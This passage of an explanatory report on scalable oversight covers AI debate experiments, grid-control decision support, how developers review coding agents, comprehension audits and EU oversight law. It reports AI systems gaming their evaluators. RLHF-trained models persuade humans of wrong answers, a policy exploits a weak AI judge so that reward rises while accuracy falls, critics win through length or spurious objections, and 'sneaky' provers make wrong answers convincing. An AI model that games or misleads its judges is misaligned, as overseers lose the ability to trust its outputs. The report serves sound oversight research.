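Consultancy is in one respect an unfair test, because few people would use an AI that was wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions published criticism of its use as a baseline. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a more realistic version in which the AI defended its own answer. That answer was correct on 71% to 88% of the questions, depending on the type of task. The judges, which were weaker AI systems, found the AI equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so their approval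 gave no further evidence that an answer was correct. When an opponent argued against the AI, the judges rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

### Judges who lack knowledge, not a text

The same study covered nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and university-level science. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Compared with no help, debate clearly helped most judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but it helped little or not at all when they all had the same information. Judges who were allowed to read the text themselves did best. Kenton and colleagues used only AI judges, so newer experiments with people are more relevant to operators.

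*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after receiving help. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Consultancy lowered accuracy most among people who started with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to 55.9%. It did not reproduce the gain from questioning an AI in Khan's experiment.

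*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 507 people and a newer AI, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

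This result is only weak evidence for debate. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so making people doubt a false belief would have been enough to raise their score. The percentages fit 53 right answers from 92 people, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The percentages for consultancy fit 39 right answers from 80 people, and a final gap this large between the two groups would appear by chance about one time in four. The two recent experiments point the same way, which makes it more likely that debate is better, but neither result comes close to the 88% that people reached with marked quotations.

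Debaters can also win by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people debates about detective stories. They found that tricks such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

### Human judges and AI judges

People were better judges than AI systems in Khan's experiment, especially in consultancy (78% against 54%). They were underconfident after debates, while the AI judges were overconfident. The AI judges also favoured longer arguments and sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 mistakes that their strongest AI judge made on logic puzzles and traced 11 to the judge's faulty logic. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw, but the judge did not make use of it.

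Carro's title suggests that people still have this advantage, but the comparison is uneven. Several of the AI judges already answered about 85% or more of the questions correctly without help, so they had less room to improve. Debate raised GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 85% to 79% was not statistically significant, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's drop from 72% to 48% was. The researchers also instructed models to hold true or false beliefs, so that they started near 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60%, a gain fairly similar to people's, but did not improve Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as whether the judge is human.

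*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation from experiments with AI judges. Debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A capable AI critic usually has this advantage over a person judging an unfamiliar subject, but not over an AI judge that already knows the subject. The paper also cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate worked best but every method worked less well as the supervised AI became stronger.

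Using several judges helped people more than it helped AI systems. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts after a debate and gave confident judges more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate first brought no further improvement. Panels of identical AI judges tended to follow the majority, and judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one (26% against 18% in panels of three). A grid company that wanted a second opinion would probably do better to collect people's verdicts separately than to have them discuss the question first.

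### Training on human approval

Judges' mistakes affect more than the decision in front of them, because developers use people's verdicts to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI learns to give answers that this model rates highly. If the raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, the AI learns to give answers that sound right, even if they are wrong. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of this problem.

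Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback can teach a model to persuade its evaluators even when it is wrong. They also tried rewarding a model only for correct answers. Its answers improved, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On reading questions, its explanations were often so unconvincing that people chose "unsure". An operator who judges an AI by how persuasive its reasons are could therefore accept wrong answers that are well argued and reject correct answers that are poorly explained.

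Debate may make it safer to train an AI on a judge's approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker AI as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the AI learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic trained from the same model argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

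The best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for an AI trained directly on the right answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is the more useful result because developers without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so would not know when to stop training.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials, it learned to write at length and won almost every time, because the judge preferred longer text. The researchers had to cap its text at 150 words, which sometimes left too little room to explain a real flaw. They report that a similar study by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, improved accuracy but ended with a critic that misled the judge with spurious objections. Nobody has shown that human judges would resist this kind of exploitation. Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no documented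 case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods like these in production.

### Training for answers people can check

Developers can also train an AI to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained a larger model to write solutions that the verifier would accept, rewarding it for correct ones in its role as a "helpful" prover and for wrong ones in its role as a "sneaky" prover. Each round of training gave the verifier new examples of misleading solutions to learn from.

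The helpful prover became more accurate during training, and the verifier became harder to fool. People who had limited time to check solutions also got better at judging the helpful prover's work, although the training had used only the small verifier. This is promising for operators, who rarely have much time and cannot check millions of training examples.

An AI rewarded for being both correct and easy to follow may end up less accurate than one rewarded only for being correct, because the method or explanation that a weak checker can follow is not always the one most likely to give the right answer. The 2026 debate experiment gives a rough idea of the size of this loss of accuracy, because its AI was also rewarded for satisfying a weaker judge. That AI's best accuracy was 2.6 percentage points below that of the AI trained on the right answers. The loss could easily be larger on problems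 whose best solutions are hard to explain, which are the ones where an operator most needs help.

People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. The training that made correct answers clearer also made wrong ones more convincing, and an operator who sees only the finished answer may not know which kind it is. A certificate avoids this problem because it can be checked mechanically. When nobody can fully write down a plan's requirements, clarity helps only if the developer has trained the AI to be right as well as convincing.

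## Observed use in control rooms, software teams and AI research

Researchers who run experiments on oversight know the right answers, so they can count the mistakes people miss. People who use AI at work rarely have known answers to check against. Studies of AI use at work rely on interviews, accounts by the tools' own developers and counts of review comments. These sources are fairly good evidence of how people check an AI's solutions, but much weaker evidence of how often they accept a bad one.

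### GridOptions in a Dutch control room

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has a program called GridOptions that suggests switching plans for the next day. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission operator's control room, and later in the same paper as "one of the first". Jan Viebahn of TenneT co-wrote the paper and helped develop GridOptions, so this is partly the developers' own account.

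*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes the tool's first version, which covers nine substations in an area where new solar parks have changed how power flows. Opening a switch called a busbar coupler divides a substation into two connection points, which sends power along different lines. A plan lists which couplers are open at each time of day. Operators study the next day's grid in the evening and can wait about an hour for suggestions, so they have far more time than the operator with six minutes.

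The program builds its plans in five steps:

1. It calculates the load on every line for each time of day and each allowed combination of open couplers, using a fast approximation. It also calculates the loads if any single component fails, which engineers call the N-1 test.
2. It keeps a selection of the layouts that stay within the limits for long stretches of the day.
3. It treats the day as a map on which each point is a layout at a certain time. Moving from one point to the next has a cost, which depends on the line loads and the amount of switching. The program finds the cheapest routes through the day, then gives the objectives different random weights and searches again.
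4. It groups the resulting plans by the substations they switch. From each group it picks the best plan on each objective, the best on average and a few with very little switching, which leaves about 20 to 30 plans.
5. The simulator that operators already use checks those plans with a more accurate calculation.

The grouping gives operators real alternatives, because the 20 plans with the best scores could easily be near-copies of each other.

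Operators see a table with each plan's heaviest line load over the day, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. They can open a plan to examine individual lines. Operators prefer to keep every coupler closed when it is safe, but in one example doing so fails the N-1 test for many hours. Switching two substations in the morning removes nearly all the overloads.

This display follows the idea of evaluative AI because it compares options without recommending one. But operators cannot enter their own plan and compare it with the computer's, a feature Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest adding. An operator who wants to keep a hospital on two supplies can look for a suitable plan in the table, but has to test any plan that isn't listed elsewhere.

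At first, TenneT did not let the program produce new plans every day. The calculations took too long, and Viebahn and colleagues feared that a stream of unfamiliar plans would overwhelm operators, who need to understand a plan thoroughly before they use it. In the first deployment, the simulator therefore tested the same shortlist of plans against each day's new forecast. The developers updated the list perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with the operators.

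This arrangement resembles the low-bandwidth oracle that chooses from 32 plans people have already studied. It improves on the oracle, whose plans people had to think of themselves, because GridOptions can find plans that nobody had considered and still give operators time to understand them. However, the list will not include a plan suited only to tomorrow's unusual weather.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%, and that the program's plans are significantly better than those operators often consider. These figures compare plans in a simulator and do not measure which plans operators chose or whether they would have noticed a bad one. *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, a page on the EU's research website CORDIS, lists among the project's publications a 2025 user-experience evaluation of an AI tool for grid congestion,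 probably GridOptions. As with the flight planner, even a favourable result would be weak evidence of good decisions.

### Plans missing from the list

Operators who compare 20 or 30 plans cannot tell whether a better one is missing. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that finds every plan worth considering within set limits on switching and complexity. A plan is worth considering if no other plan is at least as good on all four of TenneT's objectives and better on at least one. For a heavily congested day on the Dutch grid, the search took less than three minutes once the line loads were known.

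The method found plans that needed little switching and caused no calculated overloads. A more ordinary search, which improved its plans by random variation and selection, had missed them. The researchers did not compare their method with GridOptions, so it is unclear whether operators at TenneT have been missing such plans.

The list is complete only for the four objectives, which do not include voltage. Groeneveld and colleagues warn that a plan with no calculated overloads may still have voltage or stability problems. The Iberian blackout showed how serious such an omission can be.

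Operators' refusals can help fill such gaps. *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers showed possible grid layouts to experts at European grid companies and asked "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into written requirements, such as keeping voltages safe and coordinating with neighbouring grids. When operators explain a refusal, their reasons can improve every later plan instead of only blocking the current one. The experts could object only to faults they recognised in the layouts they saw, so the requirements may still be incomplete.

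### The AI4REALNET project

AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. It has a budget of about €4 million and runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe its three ways of dividing work between people and AI:

- Full human control with AI help. The AI gathers information and may suggest decisions, but only people carry them out. GridOptions works this way.
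- Joint decision-making. People and the AI both observe, decide and act, keep each other informed, and learn from each other.
- Full AI control. The AI carries out whole functions, and a person directs them without needing to see how they work. If something fails, people must be able to take over in as much detail as necessary.

The third arrangement is the most demanding in a crisis, because the person who takes over may have had little recent practice at the work and must deal with a situation that the AI has just failed to handle.

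People still do most grid and air traffic control work without much AI. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues report in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* that grid engineers look for remedies by hand and check them in a simulator. Air traffic supervisors decide when to split or merge sectors of airspace using information scattered across several systems. The time available for checking depends on the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action takes. If a line will overload in twelve minutes and the switching takes six, the operator has six minutes to decide. A plan that takes nine minutes to carry out would leave only three, even if it were easier to understand.

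CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to September 2025, lists "what-if" visual tools among the project's results. Such tools generally let a person change a decision and see its likely consequences, so operators could use them to assess their own ideas as well as the AI's. The report also describes a test plan with 62 measures and 12 scenarios, and protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust, but it gives no results from operators. Bessa's slides from February 2026 described the software as still under test, with its parts due to be combined in April.

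*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) tests a program in one of the project's simulated environments, where it controls a 186-line grid by itself in five-minute steps over a week. The paper reports that the program had the second-best ratio of score to computing time among the five top-ranked entries in a competition. The program's best learned method for ranking actions only tied with a rule that people had designed by hand. This is mildly encouraging for oversight, because people can read a hand-designed rule, but the result applies only to the models tested.

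People have a larger role in a British simulator described in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026). Qualified air traffic controllers can watch AI agents direct simulated aircraft, question the agents, take over individual aircraft and replay what happened. Controllers can see an agent's planned manoeuvres only if the agent provides them. Training specialists at NATS, Britain's main air traffic service, supplied some test scenarios, which belong to a course that usually takes human trainees five months. Replay could let a controller handle the same traffic with and without the AI, a comparison that is impossible with real aircraft.

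### How developers check coding agents

Software developers have much more experience of approving an AI's finished work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents, which plan and carry out programming tasks. All used the agents at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place in July and August 2025. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers relied on the developers' own accounts and did not observe them at work or test their code.

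The developers began overseeing the agents before any code existed. They wrote standing instructions, listed forbidden actions, and worked out plans with the agents. Many split a task into small pieces that they could test separately, which applies the question-only proposal's limit on answer size. One developer said that agents given more freedom would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one.

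Once an agent was running, the developers rarely watched it. Most never deliberately looked at its reasoning, and those who did tended to skim. They concentrated on the finished work, especially the plan, the test results and a display of the changed lines. How closely they read depended on the project. One developer, whose colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the software worked, read and approved every line of serious projects. Another let agents "run wild" on demonstration prototypes.

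Modifying the code was harder than accepting it. A developer who wanted to make a small change, such as a different font size, spent quite a bit of time understanding code they had not written. If developers asked the agent to make a correction instead, it might also change other parts of the program, so they felt they had to review everything again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts that developers used to review finished code:

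- They treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had done good work.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's summary or a diagram for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line, and "they looked legit".

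Tests are probably the best of these shortcuts, because they can expose a mistake that the developer does not understand. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests captured exactly what the customer wanted. But that condition is hard to meet, and Dhanorkar and colleagues cite studies in which an agent's repairs passed the tests but did not work. A plan is weaker evidence because the agent may not follow it.

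Trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject is the most worrying shortcut, because developers then check less carefully where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, although both could have made the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to limited time, not as laziness. This seems fair, since nobody can examine everything an agent does. But without a count of the faults that got through, we cannot tell which shortcuts were good enough. The developers also gave agents fairly small tasks, so the findings may not hold for the longer tasks that agents now handle.

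### Too much to read or too hard to judge

The developers who skimmed code could have judged it with more time, whereas the developer working in Go read every line but knew little about the language. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume, the problem for those who skimmed, will overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

A team with too many changes to review needs a different remedy from a team whose changes are too hard to judge. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 changes to a program, 50 of them faulty, and a reviewer has time to read 100. If the reviewer picks changes at random and recognises every fault, they will find about five faulty changes. They can then estimate that 5% of all the changes are faulty and decide whether to stop the release. Ten such reviewers could check every change. But if the changes are too hard to judge, more reviewers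 or more time will not help. The team then needs another kind of check, such as a certificate or a good set of tests.

Bodkin and colleagues give several signs that AI companies face the first problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reports that by August 2026 its Claude model "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. One Anthropic employee described days "where everything breaks and I don't understand why". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looked at raw code anymore.

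Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they could detect no AI-written changes, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, 17% of accepted changes showed traces of AI use, and the true share must be at least that high. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024.

The share of changes that another person reviewed stayed at about 80% for changes without detected AI use. For changes with detected AI use, it was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. For automated accounts that submitted at least 300 changes in a quarter, the share fell from about half to less than 30%, or to about 40% when counting only projects that were active throughout.

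Reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with detected AI use and to 46% for other changes. A manager who tracked only the share of changes reviewed would have missed this decline.

Reviewers appear to have written about as many comments as before and spread them over nearly three times as much code, so the drop in comments per line does not mean that they worked less. If a contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and receives 36% to 46% as many comments per line, the total number of comments is 1.0 to 1.3 times what it was. This calculation is rough because the two figures come from different groups of changes, but it fits the argument about volume well.

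Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. Reviewers may have had less to say because automated tools had already caught simple mistakes, or because the additional code was repetitive. The fall in comments on changes without detected AI use could mean that overloaded reviewers paid less attention to everything, or that many of those changes involved AI use that went undetected.

### How a comprehension audit would work

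Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would directly test whether people understand the work they approve. Independent experts would pick a piece of an AI company's research, such as an experiment or a change to how it trains a model, and question the people responsible for it. The session would resemble a doctoral oral exam and might last up to 90 minutes. Staff could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

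The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and how the team reached its conclusions. At least one person must be able to answer these questions about each important part, but nobody has to understand all of it. Staff also do not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field can.

The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands that work. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's permission to release anything. The company must not discipline individuals for gaps in their knowledge, so that people are honest about them.

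The audit tests whether someone properly understands the system, as the tracing condition for meaningful human control requires. An auditor at a grid company could use the same method, for example by picking a switching plan that an operator had approved and asking why it moved the generators to an intermediate setting first.

A company would not need to audit everything. If a fraction f of its work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

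1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the rate is 5%, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. The method is therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding, but poor at finding a single badly understood component unless the auditors know where to look.

Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditor time and 150 hours of staff time. They acknowledge that a pilot with no failures could mean either that staff understood their work or that the audits were too easy. Staff might also study just before an audit, so the auditors would give little notice and ask what people understood when they approved the work. Auditors who depend on the company for income or access might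 hesitate to fail it.

Passing an audit would not prove that a team catches mistakes, because someone could explain a program's design very well and still overlook a fault in it. But there is some evidence that explaining a design and finding its faults are related abilities. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which participation in code review predicted how many defects appeared after release, and reviewers generally say that understanding a change is the hardest part of reviewing it.

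### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Audits depend on people being able to understand the work when they have a reason to try. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people may gradually lose that ability, because "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who mostly approves an agent's work gets less practice doing it, becomes less familiar with the details and finds the next decision harder to judge. The better the agent works, the less practice the person gets. Bainbridge described the same irony in industrial automation in 1983.

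Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself through training. If developers train an agent on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent will learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careful review even less likely. They present this loop as a possibility. Experiments support part of it, because training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing.

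The evidence cited for skill loss is mixed. It includes research on "deskilling", loss of vigilance and reduced critical thinking, and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions. That study suggests that people do less mental work while a computer helps them, but it is weaker evidence that they lose the ability to work without that help.

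Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, are more persuasive. Developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI were worse afterwards at understanding concepts, reading code and finding faults, and were not significantly faster on average. This shows that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill, but not that experienced developers lose skills they already have.

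Mitchell and colleagues also rely on Dhanorkar's interviews, in which developers described feeling distant from code they had not written. Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent. The researchers interviewed each developer only once, so the interviews can show that developers had a difficulty but not that there was a decline over time.

Some evidence suggests otherwise. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite field observations by Huang and colleagues that experienced developers rarely accept an agent's code without steering and editing it. The steady 80% review rate in open-source projects suggests that people have not stopped checking. During Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, people who saw only an AI's evidence became better at telling real themes from false ones. None of these findings covers years of routine approval, when Mitchell and colleagues expect the harm to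 occur.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that it will fail.

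Most of their evidence concerns people who let a computer do a task, not people whose job is to check the result. A reviewer who has to predict an agent's mistakes, run tests and defend each approval may well keep or even improve their skills. There is therefore better evidence that people lose a skill, or never gain it, when they don't practise it than that oversight itself harms their skills.

### Changes that might preserve skill

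Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the job. The software could ask people to record their own answer before they see the agent's, or to say what evidence would change their mind. It could also ask for approval less often and group related actions, so people save their attention for decisions that need judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff and make sure reviewers do not benefit from approving the work.

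The most direct remedy for skill loss is to have people regularly do the task without AI. A grid operator might clear a simulated overload by hand every week. This practice would also give the operator an alternative after refusing an AI's plan. But it will not help much with problems that people could never solve without AI, such as finding the best of billions of switching sequences.

Other proposals are less certain to work. Asking people to answer before seeing the AI's answer is a form of cognitive forcing, which reduced overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals but didn't improve overall accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest measuring how quickly people give approval and how often they disagree with the agent, but warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to improve the numbers. A low rate of disagreement could result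 from either a tired reviewer or an improved agent.

### Estimating the mistakes that nobody noticed

Records of ordinary work include the mistakes that people caught, but not those they missed. If a team reports 50 faulty changes one year and 30 the next, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have become less careful. A comparison group would help distinguish these explanations, but companies usually give a new tool to everyone who could use it. TenneT could, for example, show operators the GridOptions shortlist on randomly chosen evenings and compare the plans they adopt with and without it.

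Mitchell and colleagues are among those who recommend testing reviewers with planted errors. A company can also use the results to estimate how many real errors people missed:

total real errors ≈ real errors caught ÷ share of planted errors caught

Suppose a company plants 20 bad plans, and its reviewers catch 12 of them, or 60%. If they also catch 30 real bad plans, there were probably about 50 real ones, and about 20 got through.

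With only 20 planted plans, the true share that reviewers catch could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so between 7 and 53 real bad plans may have got through. Planting more bad plans would narrow the range, but it would take more of the reviewers' time, and the company would have to remove every planted plan before anyone carried it out.

The method also assumes that planted errors are as easy to notice as real ones. An engineer can take a sound switching plan and add a step that overloads a line, but cannot plant a kind of fault that nobody has thought of. Reviewers could therefore catch every planted error and still approve a plan with an effect as unexpected as the rise in voltage before the Iberian blackout.

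## What laws require of human overseers, and how those rules have been judged

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, probably the most detailed legal rule on human oversight of AI, lists what overseers must be able to do. An operator who cannot judge any of a system's outputs could arguably do most of what it lists. The article does not require anyone to count the mistakes an overseer catches, and companies that test their reviewers with planted errors do so by choice.

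### Who has to comply, and when

*Article 14*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the text as amended in July 2026. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The duties fall on companies rather than the operator. The provider, usually the developer, must supply the system in a form that lets overseers do their job. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months.

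High-risk systems include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed sensitive uses. One listed use is as a safety component in the electricity supply, so a planner that clears overloads would probably count. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents are not automatically high-risk. Many coding agents probably fall outside Article 14.

The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, available on the EU's law database EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company that installs a planner in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14.

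### Whether someone who cannot evaluate the output could meet each duty

Article 14 lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose again that a grid operator receives a dozen-step switching plan, cannot tell whether it is good, and can only accept or refuse it.

The operator must understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies. They can largely do this without evaluating any plan. They can learn that the planner ignores voltage, or that it does badly when the wind forecast is wrong. They would notice a plan that named a nonexistent substation, but not one with a subtle fault.

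Overseers must also remain aware of automation bias. A short training course could achieve this, but knowing about the bias does not enable them to tell which plans are wrong.

The duty to interpret the output correctly matters most here, but its meaning is unclear. It could mean knowing what an output refers to, for example that "97%" is the chance that every line stays within its thermal limit for the next hour, which the operator can do. It could also mean judging whether 97% is right, which the operator cannot do. The article refers to the interpretation tools available, which suggests the first, weaker meaning.

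Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. An operator can disregard a plan with a "refuse" button, but overriding it well requires an alternative, and nobody can undo a blackout by reversing the switching that caused it. Overseers must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Stopping a planner is easy, but it does not relieve the overloaded line.

If "interpret" has its weaker meaning, an operator who cannot evaluate any plan could do nearly everything on the list. The general requirement of effective oversight is harder to meet, because a reviewer who refuses good and bad plans at the same rate does not make the approved ones any safer. A court could reasonably conclude that Article 14 requires a real ability to evaluate outputs. No court has had to decide this, since the article does not apply yet. The amended Act requires the Commission to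 issue guidelines on the article.

A company might reply that its overseers work as a team. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which specialists follow a system's performance over days or weeks. Engineers who test the planner every month could supply some of the evaluation that the operator cannot. They would notice if the planner was getting worse, but they would not stop a bad plan on the night it was produced.

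Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is the only part of the article that requires anyone to check a particular output.

A second check helps only if the reviewers can to some degree tell good outputs from bad. The competent reviewer in the earlier example cut the share of bad plans among those accepted from 5% to 2.3%. If two such reviewers made their mistakes independently and both had to approve, the share would fall to about 1%. The rule has an exception for policing, migration and border control, where EU or national law may treat a second check as disproportionate.

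The US Defense Department's standard is less detailed. Its Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer who approves a target after twenty seconds exercises some judgment, but it is unclear from the phrase alone whether that is enough.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22 does not apply to the grid operator's switching plan, because the plan is not a decision about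 an individual.

The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, because a company could add an employee who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) partly closed it in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, the agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

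The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this argument. If the lender alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it lacked the information. The Court of Justice shared this concern. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

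Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The law may still change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that amendments to the GDPR were under negotiation in summer 2026.

The ruling could affect a system like Scientist AI, whose only output is a probability. If bank staff nearly always followed its estimate of whether a customer would repay, the estimate would probably count as the decision, however honest the system was.

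The Court's test measures how much people rely on a score, not whether they can tell when it is wrong. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants because of low scores, and staff who cannot judge the scores overturn 200 of the refusals at random. The bank would look less dependent on the score, but its decisions would be no better informed. Staff who follow a highly accurate score 98% of the time may be right to do so, but they would fail the test.

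### Whether people have the abilities the rules assume

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) summarises the three approaches he found: restricting solely automated decisions, emphasising human discretion, and requiring meaningful human input. Green objects that all three rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively (quoted in *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026). He argues that the policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid responsibility for the harm.

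Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean mentioning a human in the loop to make a system look safe. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than the person and improved it otherwise.

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals, people with the AI did about 18 points worse than the AI alone but 15 points better than people alone. A more accurate AI could widen the first gap and still raise the combined score, so Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to worse outcomes doesn't follow. The review is good evidence that adding a person does not automatically help, but weaker evidence about overseers whose job is to catch rare disasters, because rare cases barely affect average accuracy.

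A compulsory human check can also do harm. Chiodo and colleagues describe the 2019 Notre-Dame fire in Paris, which involved an ordinary alarm system, not AI. French alarms did not call the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts. An employee on his third day in the job sent a guard to look, and the guard climbed to the wrong attic. The brigade got the call more than 30 minutes after the first alarm.

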